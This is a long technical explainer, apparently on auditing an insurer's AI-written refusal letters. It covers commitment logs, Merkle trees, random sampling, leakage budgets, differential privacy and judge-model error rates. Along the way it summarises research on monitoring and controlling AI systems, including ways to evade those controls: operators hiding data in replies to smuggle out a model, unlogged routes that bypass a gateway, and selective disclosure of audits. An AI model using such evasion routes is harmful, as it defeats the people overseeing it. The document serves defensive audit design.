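The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, so it doesn't cover letters the insurer has faked. It also treats a gateway run by another team in the same firm as independent. That is reasonable when the concern is an agent or its developers, but an insurer's management could put pressure on both teams, so the second record should come from outside the company.

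### Committing to each reply as it is sent

In the seven-step procedure, the insurer commits to its replies at the end of the month, which gives it weeks to remove the bad ones. It can remove most of that opportunity by committing to each reply when it sends it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that compliance guidance also favours records made at the time of the event over ones reconstructed afterwards. It also treats whether a log is complete under real load as a separate question from whether anyone can alter it. A log that falls behind on a busy day can lose entries even if nobody cheats, so the insurer's software should hold each reply until the log has accepted its commitment.

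The simplest structure for such a log is a hash chain, which also served to combine software layers into one measurement:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *c*ₙ)

Here *c*ₙ is the commitment to letter *n*, and *h*ₙ is the head of the chain after that letter. If the insurer edits or deletes the second of four letters, the head no longer matches. If it deletes the last two letters, the chain ends at *h*₂, which is still the correct head for the two that remain.

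Negi and Beshane (2026) document this gap in their own software, PerceptFence, a prototype designed to remove passwords and personal details from a shared screen before an AI assistant reads it. PerceptFence logs its decisions, without the sensitive text, in a hash chain. Its check of the chain detects edited or reordered entries but accepts a log with the end cut off. It also accepts an empty log, because an empty list contains no broken links. The log exists only in the computer's memory, and Negi and Beshane do not claim that it is complete or would survive a crash.

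To detect a shortened log, someone outside the insurer has to hold the latest head and the entry count. If the auditor has *h*₄ and a count of four on file, a log that stops at *h*₂ fails the check. The outside copy also prevents the insurer from replacing the whole chain undetected. The insurer could still drop replies sent since the last copy. It sends about 280 an hour on average, so it could drop roughly that many between hourly copies, or 6,700 between daily ones.

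A hash chain is inconvenient for checking a single letter, because the auditor has to recompute every step from that letter to the head. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. It combines commitments in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one digest, the root, is left. For four letters:

- *N*₁₂ = *H*(*c*₁, *c*₂)
- *N*₃₄ = *H*(*c*₃, *c*₄)
- *R* = *H*(*N*₁₂, *N*₃₄)

The insurer publishes the root, *R*. To prove later that letter 3 was in the set, it gives the auditor the letter, its opening key, *c*₄ and *N*₁₂. The auditor computes *c*₃ from the letter and key, then *N*₃₄, then *R*. If the result matches the published root, letter 3 was in the set when the insurer published the root and hasn't changed since. The auditor learns nothing about the text of the other three letters. Doubling the archive adds only one digest to the proof, so a proof for one letter in an archive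 of 200,000 takes 18 digests.

A Merkle tree doesn't prove completeness either. *R* would be a valid root even if the insurer had sent a fifth letter and never added it to the tree.

### Public logs and customers' receipts

The insurer could post its roots to a public append-only log, where entries can be added but not changed or removed. Imamura describes a design by Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues that records claims about software in such a log and returns a receipt for each claim. If the insurer posted a root and a count to a similar service every hour, it couldn't show the auditor and a court different histories.

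Customers could also get a receipt with each reply, containing a serial number, a commitment, the opening key and the insurer's signature. A customer whose refusal letter omitted the appeal route could then check whether the published tree includes that letter. If it doesn't, her signed receipt is evidence that the insurer issued the letter and left it out of the tree.

Most customers would never check, but only a few need to. If the insurer omits 140 letters and each recipient has a 1% chance of checking, the chance that at least one discovers the omission is about 76%. If each recipient has only a 0.1% chance of checking, the chance of discovery falls to about 13%.

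The auditor can improve these odds by posing as a customer. *IMMACULATE* (2026) uses this approach to check that a provider of language models runs the model it advertises. The provider returns a commitment to the model's token scores with each response. The auditor identifies itself only after receiving the responses, so the provider can't prepare special answers for the audit. The auditor then demands proof that the responses came from the advertised model. An insurance regulator could arrange for test customers to file claims that the insurer ought to refuse, and then check that the insurer's letters to them appear in the log.

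Receipts can't reveal invented letters, because the insurer can log a letter to a customer who doesn't exist. Detecting these letters requires an outside delivery record, such as one from the company that carries the insurer's email. Zhao recommends checking that every logged letter has a matching delivery, to test authenticity, and that every delivery has a matching logged letter, to test completeness. To protect customers, the email company should keep only the details needed for the comparison.

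### Drawing the sample after the commitment

The enclave can read every committed letter, but a random sample is more practical for expensive checks, such as having people review the checker's verdicts. The auditor must draw the sample after the insurer commits to the letters. If the insurer knew in advance the auditor would examine letters 12, 3,051 and 77,408, it could correct those and ignore the rest.

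Neither side should choose the sample alone. The insurer would avoid its bad letters, and an auditor that the insurer pays might be tempted to do the same. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, generate shared random numbers with a coin-flip protocol, which would also work here:

1. The insurer and the auditor each pick a random number and publish a commitment to it.
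2. Both then open their commitments.
3. They combine the numbers with XOR, an operation that gives 1 wherever two bits differ and 0 wherever they match. If the insurer picked 0110 and the auditor 1010, the result is 1100.
4. A published program uses the result to select the letters.

The result is random if at least one side chose its number at random, because the other side had to fix its number before seeing the random one. A side that dislikes the result could refuse to open its commitment, so the parties should agree beforehand that refusing counts against the side that refuses.

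The insurer then has to produce every letter in the sample. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) counts a record as a failure if it is missing or doesn't match its commitment. Zhao is more lenient, and when a storage migration destroys the record of an approval, leaves the affected email undecided and reports the loss separately. The strict rule is better for the letters, because the insurer is responsible for keeping them and could otherwise avoid failures by losing the worst ones. Zhao's rule is fairer for records that someone else keeps, such as the email company's delivery log.

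### What a clean sample supports

The formula for rechecking verdicts, *P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, also applies here, with *p* as the fraction of committed replies that break the rule and *n* as the number of random draws. If 1% of replies break the rule, 299 draws have a 95% chance of including at least one violation, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

The formula assumes that the checker recognises every violation it reads. If it catches only a fraction *s* of them, the chance of detecting at least one becomes:

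*P* = 1 − (1 − *s* × *p*)ⁿ

If a checker misses a fifth of violations, *s* is 0.8. Each draw then has a 0.8% chance of revealing a violation, and the auditor needs about 373 draws for the same 95% probability.

The first formula also gives an upper limit on the violation rate when a sample is clean. If 300 random replies contain no violations, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.99% of the committed replies break the rule. If the true rate were higher, a clean sample would occur less than 5% of the time. Nearly 2,000 of the insurer's 200,000 replies could still break the rule. The rates below for a perfect checker come from Cankaya's appendix.

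| Replies checked, with no failures | Upper limit on violations (95% confidence) | Equivalent number of the insurer's replies | Upper limit if the checker misses a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 5,900 | 3.69% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1,990 | 1.24% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 600 | 0.37% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 200 | 0.12% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 60 | 0.04% |

These limits hardly depend on the size of the archive. Cankaya estimates that auditors could check one in every 1.6 million requests from a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. If none of the checks found a violation, the auditors could still rule out a violation rate above 0.028%.

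A larger sample doesn't correct a checker's systematic mistakes, and false alarms can make a sample with no failures appear to have some. At the 4% false-alarm rate assumed earlier, the judge would wrongly flag about 12 letters in such a sample of 300, and someone would have to review them before the auditor could report no failures.

Sampling only the refusals gives a stronger result about them than sampling all replies. If a tenth of all replies are refusals, a sample of 300 replies includes about 30 of them. Finding no violations in those 30 still allows a violation rate of up to 9.5% among refusals. Finding none in a sample of 300 refusals lowers that limit to 0.99%, provided that the list of refusals is complete.

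A clean sample is evidence only about the committed period and the model versions that wrote the letters. Suppose the insurer switched its assistant to a new model on 20 March. About 116 of 300 letters drawn from the whole month would come from the new model, which supports an upper limit no tighter than 2.5% for that model. The sample provides no limit for April, when the insurer may change the model again. Each log entry should therefore include the model version, so the auditor can sample each version separately.

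### Selective disclosure

If the insurer runs its own audits, it can keep drawing samples until one is clean. If 1% of replies break the rule, a sample of 300 is clean about 4.9% of the time. After 20 samples, the chance of at least one clean result is 63%, and after 60 it is 95%. The clean result would carry a valid signature, and the regulator would not see the others.

Imamura calls this selective disclosure and discusses it in the case of developers who have their secret source code tested in an enclave. A signed verdict shows the result of one audit in one configuration, but not that every other audit gave the same result. Imamura recommends that relying parties prescribe the audit configurations they require instead of accepting whatever verdicts they receive.

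The regulator could prescribe the rule, the checker, the period, the sample size and the sampling method, and limit the insurer to one audit a month. It should also set a deadline and treat a missing verdict as a failure, since the insurer could otherwise withhold a bad month's result. If the insurer had to register each audit in the public log before starting it, outsiders could see which audits had no published result.

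An audited party can also be selective about what an audit covers. Zhao's imaginary firm states that "a person approves every external email". The checkable version covers only emails that the agent sent in March with attachments, and it lets a person approve a batch in advance. These limits may be reasonable, but a customer who hears that the firm passed could easily think the audit checked the broader statement.

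Zhao therefore recommends fixing four things before anyone reads a record:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period covered
- the required records and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The insurer might claim that every refusal its assistant sent by email, chat or post from 1 to 31 March met version 2 of the refusal rule. If the claim left out chat, the insurer could use chat for refusals that broke the rule, and the claim would still be true.

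### Capturing everything with network taps

The insurer's log is complete only if its software records every reply. Network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable, don't depend on that software. Cankaya's overview, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as a working paper in June 2026, proposes using these taps to verify AI agreements between rival states.

1. Capture. A tap on each link between a group of AI servers and the outside copies everything that passes, including requests, replies, file transfers and administrators' logins. It doesn't interpret the content.
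2. Commit. The tap computes a digest of each group of data packets and sends only the digests to the verifying state. An optical splitter gives the operator an identical copy, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
3. Store. The operator keeps the original data, or the means to reproduce it, and a list of which digests belong to which requests or files.
4. Challenge. The verifier later picks digests at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers inside its own facility.
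5. Evaluate. At least three separate clusters, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, reconstruct the requests and replies. They rerun the model to confirm that it produced the recorded output and then apply the agreed rules.
6. Release. If the clusters agree, the result goes to both sides. When they find no problem, it may consist only of the digests they checked.

Separating capture from evaluation lets the taps stay simple, which gives an attacker fewer weaknesses to exploit. The complicated software runs later, on a small sample. The verifier can also examine old records with newer software, so a cheater has to anticipate checks developed after the records were captured.

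Tapping the link protects against withheld replies better than a log the operator writes, because the operator can't send anything over a tapped link without creating a digest. But it needs far more physical security. Guards or sensors have to monitor the cabling, everyone who enters the data centre and any suspicious radio or sound signals, and inspectors have to examine randomly chosen components. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% of what the monitored hardware costs, and ideally less than 1%, but these are targets, not measurements. The actual cost depends on the mix of traffic at a real AI data centre, which is still an open question.

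An operator could also hide information inside ordinary-looking replies. Cankaya and colleagues, who designed a tap in detail, estimate that the rounding differences tolerated by existing checks leave room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. At that rate, an operator with 200,000 chips running at full capacity could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Bit-exact recomputation could remove most of this room for hidden data. Nobody has yet tested the complete tap design in hardware. The team's software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Other researchers, however, have built devices that clean up traffic at that higher speed.

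The insurer's audit doesn't need most of these precautions, because the auditor is checking whether the insurer left out any letters, not whether it hid a model inside them. An outside email company could provide a similar independent record, without guards or radio sensors, by running a gateway that commits to every reply passing through it.

A gateway and a tap cover only the routes the auditor knows about. In an online discussion of the overview, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a reader objected that a government could build data centres the verifier has never heard of. Cankaya agreed and called the problem important but more political than technical. The insurer could similarly use a second assistant whose replies bypass the gateway. The auditor might detect this from the payments ledger. If the ledger showed 20,000 claims closed without payment and the gateway had recorded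 only 15,000 refusals, the insurer would have to explain the other 5,000.

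## Limiting what the audit reveals

Each result that makes an audit more convincing also reveals a little more about the private records. An auditor who is told how many of 300 sampled letters failed, and how many were unclear, learns something about those letters without reading any. The insurer and the auditor therefore need a leakage budget, which is a limit, in bits, on the total information the audit's answers may reveal.

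### Counting the bits

One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. If the auditor asks *K* questions with *A* possible answers each, there are *A*ᴷ possible sets of answers, and the leakage *L* has a ceiling:

*L* ≤ log₂(*A*ᴷ) = *K* × log₂ *A*

The ceiling applies even if the auditor chooses each question after seeing the previous answer. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves the ceiling for a single output and shows that a program reaches it only if its input fully determines the output and every output is equally likely.

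For the same 300 letters, the ceiling depends heavily on what the enclave releases. The figures below are rounded up.

| Released for 300 letters | Possible results | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A score from 0 to 999 for each letter | 1,000³⁰⁰ | 2,990 bits |
| Pass or fail for each letter | 2³⁰⁰ | 300 bits |
| The number of failures and the number of unclear letters | 45,451 | 15.5 bits |
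| The number of failures | 301 | 8.3 bits |
| One pass or fail for the whole sample | 2 | 1 bit |

The amount of information a failure count reveals grows slowly with the size of the archive. For all 200,000 of the insurer's replies, the count reveals less than 18 bits.

In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, Smith measures leakage by how much an output improves an observer's chance of guessing the secret on the first try. Each bit at most doubles that chance, averaged over the possible outputs. The number of failures among 300 letters has 301 possible values, so revealing it multiplies the chance by at most 301, for example from one in a billion to about one in 3.3 million. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) cites a theorem that extends this kind of limit to any other goal an observer might have.

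Smith argues against the more common measure, the average number of bits revealed, because it can hide a severe leak. One of the paper's example programs reveals the entire secret an eighth of the time and almost nothing otherwise. By the average measure, about seven-eighths of the information stays hidden. A checker that printed the full text of every failed letter would have the same flaw. With 140 failures in 200,000 letters, the average leak per letter would be small, but the checker would expose 140 customers' letters in full.

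### When one bit is too many

A budget in bits limits how much information the audit reveals, but not how sensitive that information is. Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan write in *Differential Privacy Under Fire* that "even one bit is too much" if it answers whether a named man watches adult films. One bit could likewise reveal whether a named woman appears among the refusals for fertility treatment in the insurer's archive.

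How much an answer reveals depends on what the observer already suspects. According to *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010), testing one guess at a random 64-bit password reveals about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average, because the answer is almost certain to be no. A yes-or-no test reveals a full bit when both answers are equally likely. Someone who already half suspects that the insurer refused a neighbour's claim would therefore learn nearly a full bit from having it confirmed or denied.

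The form of the questions also affects how much the answers reveal. Smith notes that *k* guesses like "is it *g*?" can divide the possibilities into only *k* + 1 groups, while *k* questions like "is it more than *g*?" can divide them into 2ᵏ. Twenty comparisons are enough to find the exact amount of any claim up to about £1 million, in whole pounds, whereas twenty wrong guesses rule out at most 20 amounts. Eighteen well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one customer among 200,000.

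The insurer's audit mostly avoids this problem because the auditor can't invent questions once the audit has begun. But someone could still write a checker that treats one customer's letter differently, so the insurer should read the code before it sends any letters. The auditor could also ask for a "sample" of one letter, and the count of failures would then reveal whether that customer's letter failed. The coin-flip protocol for drawing the sample prevents this, since neither side can steer the draw towards a particular letter.

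### Agentic Witnessing

Some audits can't work from one fixed rule because the auditor needs to ask follow-up questions. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a system that allows these questions within a leakage budget.

The system has three AI agents. The Verifier asks the questions and never sees the private files. The Prover acts for the organisation that owns the files. The Auditor runs in an enclave, reads the files and answers the Verifier. An audit goes as follows:

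1. The Prover signs a ticket that sets the limits, for example 40 questions from the Verifier and 50 file requests by the Auditor for each question.
2. The Prover starts the Auditor in an enclave, and both other agents check its attestation.
3. The Prover computes a digest of every file and gives the Auditor a signed list. If the Prover later sends an altered file, the Auditor stops the audit.
4. The Verifier breaks a broad question into simple true-or-false questions, choosing each in light of the earlier answers.
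5. The Auditor lists, searches and reads files until it can answer "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A fixed filter blocks any other reply.
6. The Auditor signs each answer. At the end it produces a full log of its reasoning, encrypted so that only the Prover can open it.

Each question has four possible answers, so an answer reveals at most two bits and a session of 40 questions reveals at most 80. Rowstron argues that this makes it infeasible to extract a 256-bit encryption key. This holds for one session, but four sessions could reveal 320 bits. The limit therefore has to apply to the total across all sessions and all Verifiers that might share answers.

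An eighty-bit limit also gives little protection to short facts. If the files were the insurer's letters, a hostile Verifier could use 18 questions to find a particular customer and still have 22 left to ask about her. Rowstron suggests the Prover could approve each question in advance. This would stop such searches but also let the audited party veto awkward questions.

#### The test on 21 repositories

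Rowstron tested the system on 21 collections of code that computer scientists had published with their papers, treating the code as private. The Verifier had five broad questions about each. In a second run, Rowstron gave the Verifier the wrong paper, picked at random from the same set.

| Question | Right paper | Wrong paper | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the code implement the paper? | 18 yes, 2 partial, 1 no | 21 no | 20 |
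| Is there good evidence that it produced the paper's results? | 19 yes, 2 no | 21 no | 19 |
| Is it complete and tested? | 17 yes, 4 no | 15 yes, 6 no | 6 |
| Is it of production or prototype quality? | 5 production, 16 prototype | 7 production, 14 prototype | 4 |
| Is its cryptography correct? | 5 yes, 14 no, 2 not applicable | 7 yes, 9 no, 5 not applicable | 8 |

With the wrong papers, all 42 answers to the first two questions were "no", including three that had been "no" already. This is good evidence that the system compares the code with the paper and doesn't just approve what it is shown. But a random paper usually describes a different system, so the mismatch was easy to detect. In one harder case, Rowstron had the system audit its own code against a draft of *Agentic Witnessing*, and it found that the draft described a limit on questions that the code did not yet enforce.

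The other three questions concern only the code, which was the same in both runs, yet 18 of the 63 answers (29%) changed. Rowstron puts the share at less than 20%, apparently counting all 105 answers, including the 42 about matching. Rowstron considers the changed answers borderline, but a second party that recomputed such an audit would often get a different result.

The budget was also tight. Seven of the 21 audits with the right paper used more than 40 questions in total, and one used 54. Rowstron does not say whether the five broad questions shared one budget. If each had its own, a complete audit could reveal up to 400 bits.

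The experiment did not test whether the system keeps files secret. The processor lacked the necessary enclave feature, so Rowstron emulated both the enclave and its attestation. The Auditor also sent material from the files to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which runs on Google's servers. Rowstron calls this a large compromise and describes two alternatives that the evaluation did not cover: a small model inside the enclave, or a larger one that its provider runs in its own enclave.

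### Leaks outside the answer

The 80-bit ceiling covers only the words of the answers. An observer may also see when an answer arrives, how long the encrypted message is and whether something went wrong.

Haeberlen and colleagues showed that a query's running time can reveal whether someone is in a private database. They studied PINQ and Airavat, two systems that add random noise to the results when outsiders run their own queries on such a database. A hostile query can always return zero but pause whenever it finds a particular person's record. On an unprotected system, one such query took 1.6 seconds if the person was in the database and 0.3 seconds if not. *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2024) likewise treats the running time as something the analyst observes along with the answer.

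The insurer's auditor can't insert a pause into the agreed checker, but a judge model that reasons before answering may still take longer on difficult letters because it writes more about them. If the enclave released its verdicts one at a time, the gaps between them could show which letters were close calls. If it releases only a monthly total, the timing shows only how long the whole run took.

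Encrypting the records doesn't hide the pattern of requests. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes SealCall, a service that checks an AI agent's proposed actions without decrypting them. Its privacy analysis covers the content of the requests but assumes their schedule and layout are public.

SealCall also illustrates why numerical scores reveal more than verdicts. It represents each proposed action as a list of numbers, compares it with hidden examples of unsafe actions, and returns a similarity score for each example. Someone free to choose the input could submit (1, 0, 0, …) to learn the first number of every example, then (0, 1, 0, …) to learn the second. In the version with 256 numbers per example, 256 such inputs would recover every example in full. Luo and colleagues accept this because they designed SealCall for a trusted recipient. To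 protect the examples from the recipient as well, they recommend a protocol that returns only the final prediction.

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) warns that the timing and volume of traffic can be enough to identify an enclave's users. If the signed record for a failed letter were longer than the record for one that passed, anyone watching the encrypted traffic could count the failures. The enclave should therefore pad every record to the same length.

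Error messages can also leak information. Airavat rejected a whole query if any of its code tried to change a shared variable. An attacker could write code that did so only when it found a certain record, so a rejection revealed that the record existed. The insurer's checker could leak information by accident, since a message such as "letter 3,051: unsupported alphabet" reveals something about that customer. The auditor should receive only a generic error, and the details should go to the insurer. The generic error has to count as one of the *A* possible answers.

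#### Salting the digests

Published digests can also reveal short or predictable records, so the insurer should publish commitments instead. The same applies to the proposals Gloria Z describes, in which AI companies would declare their computing work and use hashes to obscure the raw data.

Each commitment includes a secret random number, called a salt, that stops outsiders from testing guesses at the record. If the salt has 128 random bits, an outsider would have to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ salts to test a single guess.

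Every letter needs its own salt. If the insurer used one salt for the whole archive, identical letters would have identical digests. Opening one letter in a dispute would also reveal the salt for all the others, and outsiders could test guesses against the entire archive. The insurer has to keep each salt secret until it opens that commitment, whereas websites often store password salts next to the digests.

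### What protection costs the auditor

#### Fixed response times

The simplest defence against timing leaks is to make every answer take the same amount of time. Rowstron suggests 20 minutes per answer but did not build it. Forty questions would then take more than 13 hours, while the real audits with the right paper took between 20 and 85 minutes.

Haeberlen and colleagues built a finer-grained version, called Fuzz, that gives each record a fixed amount of time. If the query hasn't finished with a record in that time, Fuzz substitutes a default value and moves on. In their tests, Fuzz cut the revealing difference in running time to less than a microsecond, from over a second in most of the attacks. Ordinary queries took 2.5 to 6.8 times as long as on an unprotected system. Other researchers later found that certain numbers could still change Fuzz's running time because processors handle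 them more slowly.

Default values would be a problem in the insurer's audit because, if the judge ran out of time on a letter, a default of "pass" could hide a violation and a default of "fail" could record a false one. The time limit should therefore be well above what the longest test letter needs. An easier solution for a monthly total is to release it at a fixed hour several days after the run normally finishes, since the only drawback for the auditor is the delay.

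#### Minimum group sizes

The enclave can also refuse to release counts for small groups. Smith's example of an election shows why this helps. If *k* people are each equally likely to vote for either of two candidates, someone who sees the tally can guess every vote correctly with probability (*k* + 1) / 2ᵏ. That is 100% for one voter, 50% for three and about 11% for six. The same formula applies to a count of failures if each letter is as likely to fail as to pass. Failures are much rarer in practice, which makes guessing easier, so the minimum group size should be far higher than six.

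A minimum group size can't prevent every inference. If all the letters in a group fail, the count reveals the verdict on each. Overlapping groups are a greater danger. If 12 of 300 letters fail, but only 11 of the remaining 299 fail when the auditor leaves one out, the omitted letter must have failed. Both groups could exceed the minimum. The parties should therefore fix the groups in advance and not let them overlap.

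This protection also hides problems in small groups, where they may be worst. Suppose the insurer sends eight refusals a month in Welsh, and none explains how to appeal. With a minimum of 50 letters, the auditor would have to pool seven months of Welsh refusals to see the problem.

#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy deals with overlapping groups by adding random noise to the count. Haeberlen and colleagues give the standard definition. A randomised query *q* is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases *b* and *b*′ that differ in one record and any set of results *S*:

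Pr[*q*(*b*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*q*(*b*′) ∈ *S*]

A smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε is 0.1, changing one letter can make any result at most 10.5% more likely. The guarantee holds even if the observer already knows every other letter.

The amount of noise depends on how much one record can change the answer, and one letter can change a count of failures by at most one. With Laplace noise, the usual choice for counts, the reported count is within about 3/ε of the true count 95% of the time. At an ε of 0.1, the insurer's 140 failures would usually be reported as a number between 110 and 170, accurate enough to show that failures are rare.

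The same method works badly for a sample of 300. Even with the much weaker privacy protection of ε = 1, the noise would often turn one or two real failures into a reported zero, and would occasionally do the same to three. Three failures in 300 give an upper limit of about 2.6% on the violation rate, compared with 0.99% for no failures. A count for a single named customer would be useless, because any noise large enough to conceal the count would also conceal it from the auditor.

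Privacy losses add up across audits. For a customer who receives a letter every month, twelve monthly audits at an ε of 0.1 give a total ε of 1.2. If a customer can receive five letters in one month, protecting the customer rather than each individual letter requires five times the noise. In the systems that Haeberlen and colleagues studied, once queries have used up the total allowance, the owner can never answer another question about that database.

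Noise also complicates recomputation. If a second enclave drew fresh noise, the auditor could average the two answers to get closer to the true count. The two enclaves should instead compare their exact verdicts privately and release one noisy total. If they generate the noise from a shared seed, the auditor must not learn the seed, or it could subtract the noise. The coin-flip protocol is unsuitable for choosing the seed because it shows both sides the result.

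The software that adds the noise needs its own review. *Are We There Yet?* (2021) describes attacks on real implementations in which rounding could reveal the original value, before noise was added. It also describes a leak through the time the software takes to draw the noise.

### Explaining a failure

An auditor who receives only "fail" can't tell a real violation from a misreading. In Rowstron's test, for example, the system judged the code for a project called StreamBox complete, but Google's coding assistant, Gemini CLI, which had full access to the files, found only empty skeletons. On an earlier question, the Verifier had concluded from the Auditor's one-word answers that the repository was probably a skeleton or a basic copy of other software. But the system carries nothing over from one question to the next, and the Verifier couldn't open the files to settle the contradiction.

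A more detailed explanation would help, but it can reveal the record. If the judge model wrote 30 tokens about a failed letter, choosing from a vocabulary of 100,000, the explanation could carry almost 500 bits. An honest explanation might be "gives no reason for refusing the knee operation", which discloses the operation. Even short answers can add up to a detailed description. For a project called ALPS, the Verifier worked out from the Auditor's one-word answers that changes to the Linux kernel were missing.

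Fixed reason codes are a workable compromise. Each of the insurer's failed letters would get one of three codes: missing reason, missing appeal route, or missing both. Releasing the number of letters with each code would reveal at most 22.2 bits for a sample of 300, compared with 8.3 for the number of failures alone. The regulator could then see what the insurer needs to fix, but still couldn't check whether the judge had read the letters correctly.

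The insurer already has the letters, so it can receive the full explanation, as the Prover does in Rowstron's system. But if the judge's prompt is secret, the insurer would gradually learn from detailed explanations which phrases pass. It would be safer to give the insurer the reason codes for each letter and withhold the judge's full reasoning until the insurer disputes a verdict. A signed audit plan can specify in advance who may read that reasoning and the disputed letter.

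The affected customers need a corrected letter more than an explanation of the audit. The insurer can send them one without identifying them to the auditor. The next month's check can then confirm that every failed letter has a corrected replacement, which reveals one more bit to the auditor.

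## Wrong verdicts, manipulated records and appeals

Before the insurer sends a customer a corrected letter, someone has to confirm that the checker was right to flag the original. When violations are rare, even a fairly accurate checker can be wrong about most of the outputs it flags.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose 1% of the insurer's 200,000 replies break the refusal rule, and the checker catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

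| | Replies | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the rule | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 |
| Follow the rule | 198,000 | 3,960 | 194,040 |
| Total | 200,000 | 5,560 | 194,440 |

Only 1,600 of the 5,560 flags, about 29%, are real. If just 140 replies broke the rule, the same checker would raise about 4,110 flags, and fewer than 3% of them would be real.

The failure rate in the verdict is wrong too. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the relation between the share that a judge flags, *p*, and the true rate, θ:

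*p* = θ × *q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀)

Here *q*₁ is the judge's sensitivity, the share of real violations that it catches, and *q*₀ is its specificity, the share of proper replies that it leaves alone. The insurer's checker would flag 2.78% of replies, nearly three times the true rate. If the parties know both error rates, they can work backwards with a correction that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) takes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen:

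θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1)

For the insurer this gives 0.0078 / 0.78, or 1%.

The regulator could instead adjust the pass mark. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit on real failures, α, into a limit on flags, α′, using the judge's true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR):

α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

A regulator willing to accept violations in 1% of replies should therefore accept flags on 2.78% of them. If it set the limit on flags at 1%, the insurer would fail even in a month with no violations, because false alarms alone would reach 2%.

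Both methods need accurate error rates, and small mistakes in them matter when violations are rare. If the checker flagged 1% of proper letters but the parties assumed 2%, the corrected violation rate would be negative. To measure this false-alarm rate, people have to read letters and compare their verdicts with the checker's. A test on 1,000 proper letters would measure a 2% rate only to within about 0.9 percentage points, which is almost as large as the violation rate itself. Getting to within 0.1 points would take about 75,000 letters.

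*ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents stay within the limits set for them, but its judge flags too many violations. Its main results are the violations that mechanical checks confirm and an uncorrected total that adds the judge's flags. It reports a total corrected for judge error only to show how much that error could matter. The insurer could likewise report missing appeal paragraphs, which ordinary code can confirm, separately from the judge's verdicts on whether letters give a reason.

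### Violations that nobody flags

The 400 missed violations are harder to deal with, because nobody appeals against a pass. The insurer has no reason to, and the customer doesn't know that the checker read her letter. A random sample of 300 unflagged replies would have a better than even chance of containing none of these violations.

A judge model can also miss most defects without anyone noticing. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's ordering assistant for a coffee brand in Singapore. A judge model scored each test conversation, and an automatic gate decided whether the conversation passed. In one batch, people reading the transcripts found nine recurring problems, and the gate had caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, and the gate had caught none.

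The judge had noted a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220 conversations. But its scoring form had only three categories, so it filed 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmation or the shopping cart under "brand voice". The gate didn't use the judge's scores anyway. It failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed, didn't respond or failed a fixed test. Zhang, Wang and Lei point out that the Rogan–Gladen correction can't recover the true defect rate from a gate that flags nothing.

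These are small samples from one product, but another system could easily have the same fault. The insurer's checker might detect a missing reason but have no field to record it in. Before the audit, the parties should run letters with known violations through the whole system and confirm that each violation appears in the monthly total.

### The auditor-in-a-box design

Someone who can read the letter can settle an appeal against a flag, but the auditor can't read it. The auditor-in-a-box design (2026) lets the audited party contest a flag inside the enclave. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* describes the design's main use, monitoring conversations with AI models.

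AI companies use classifiers to monitor users' conversations for misuse, such as attempts to develop biological weapons. The same classifier could pick out users by their political views if someone changed the description of what to flag, and customers can't see that description. Some customers therefore insist that the company retain nothing, but then it can't detect misuse spread over several innocent-looking messages.

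The design works as follows:

1. Agree on a plan. The two sides write down the inputs, every computation and every output. Each computation is either a piece of Python code or a prompt for a named open model. Both sides sign the whole plan and each part of it, and any change of scope needs new signatures.
2. Encrypt the logs. The company encrypts each conversation with the enclave's attested public key and stores only the encrypted version. The private key stays tied to the same software on the same chip, so the company can't read its own logs.
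3. Check the question. When the company wants to search the logs, the enclave first compares its question with the signed scope. It never runs a question outside that scope.
4. Limit the answer. Ordinary code controls what leaves the enclave and can restrict it to one bit per run, whatever the model writes.
5. Hear appeals. If the model flags something, the party responsible for it has a fixed time to show that the flag was a mistake.

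An appeal can take two forms. In an edit appeal, the party makes the smallest change to the record that removes the flag, such as correcting a garbled word, and the enclave runs the check again. In a follow-up appeal, the party proposes another question whose answer would explain the flag. If the model flagged a reference to a politician, for example, the party could ask whether the name belongs to one of its internal products. Both forms run inside the enclave under signed prompts, so neither side sees more than the agreed answer.

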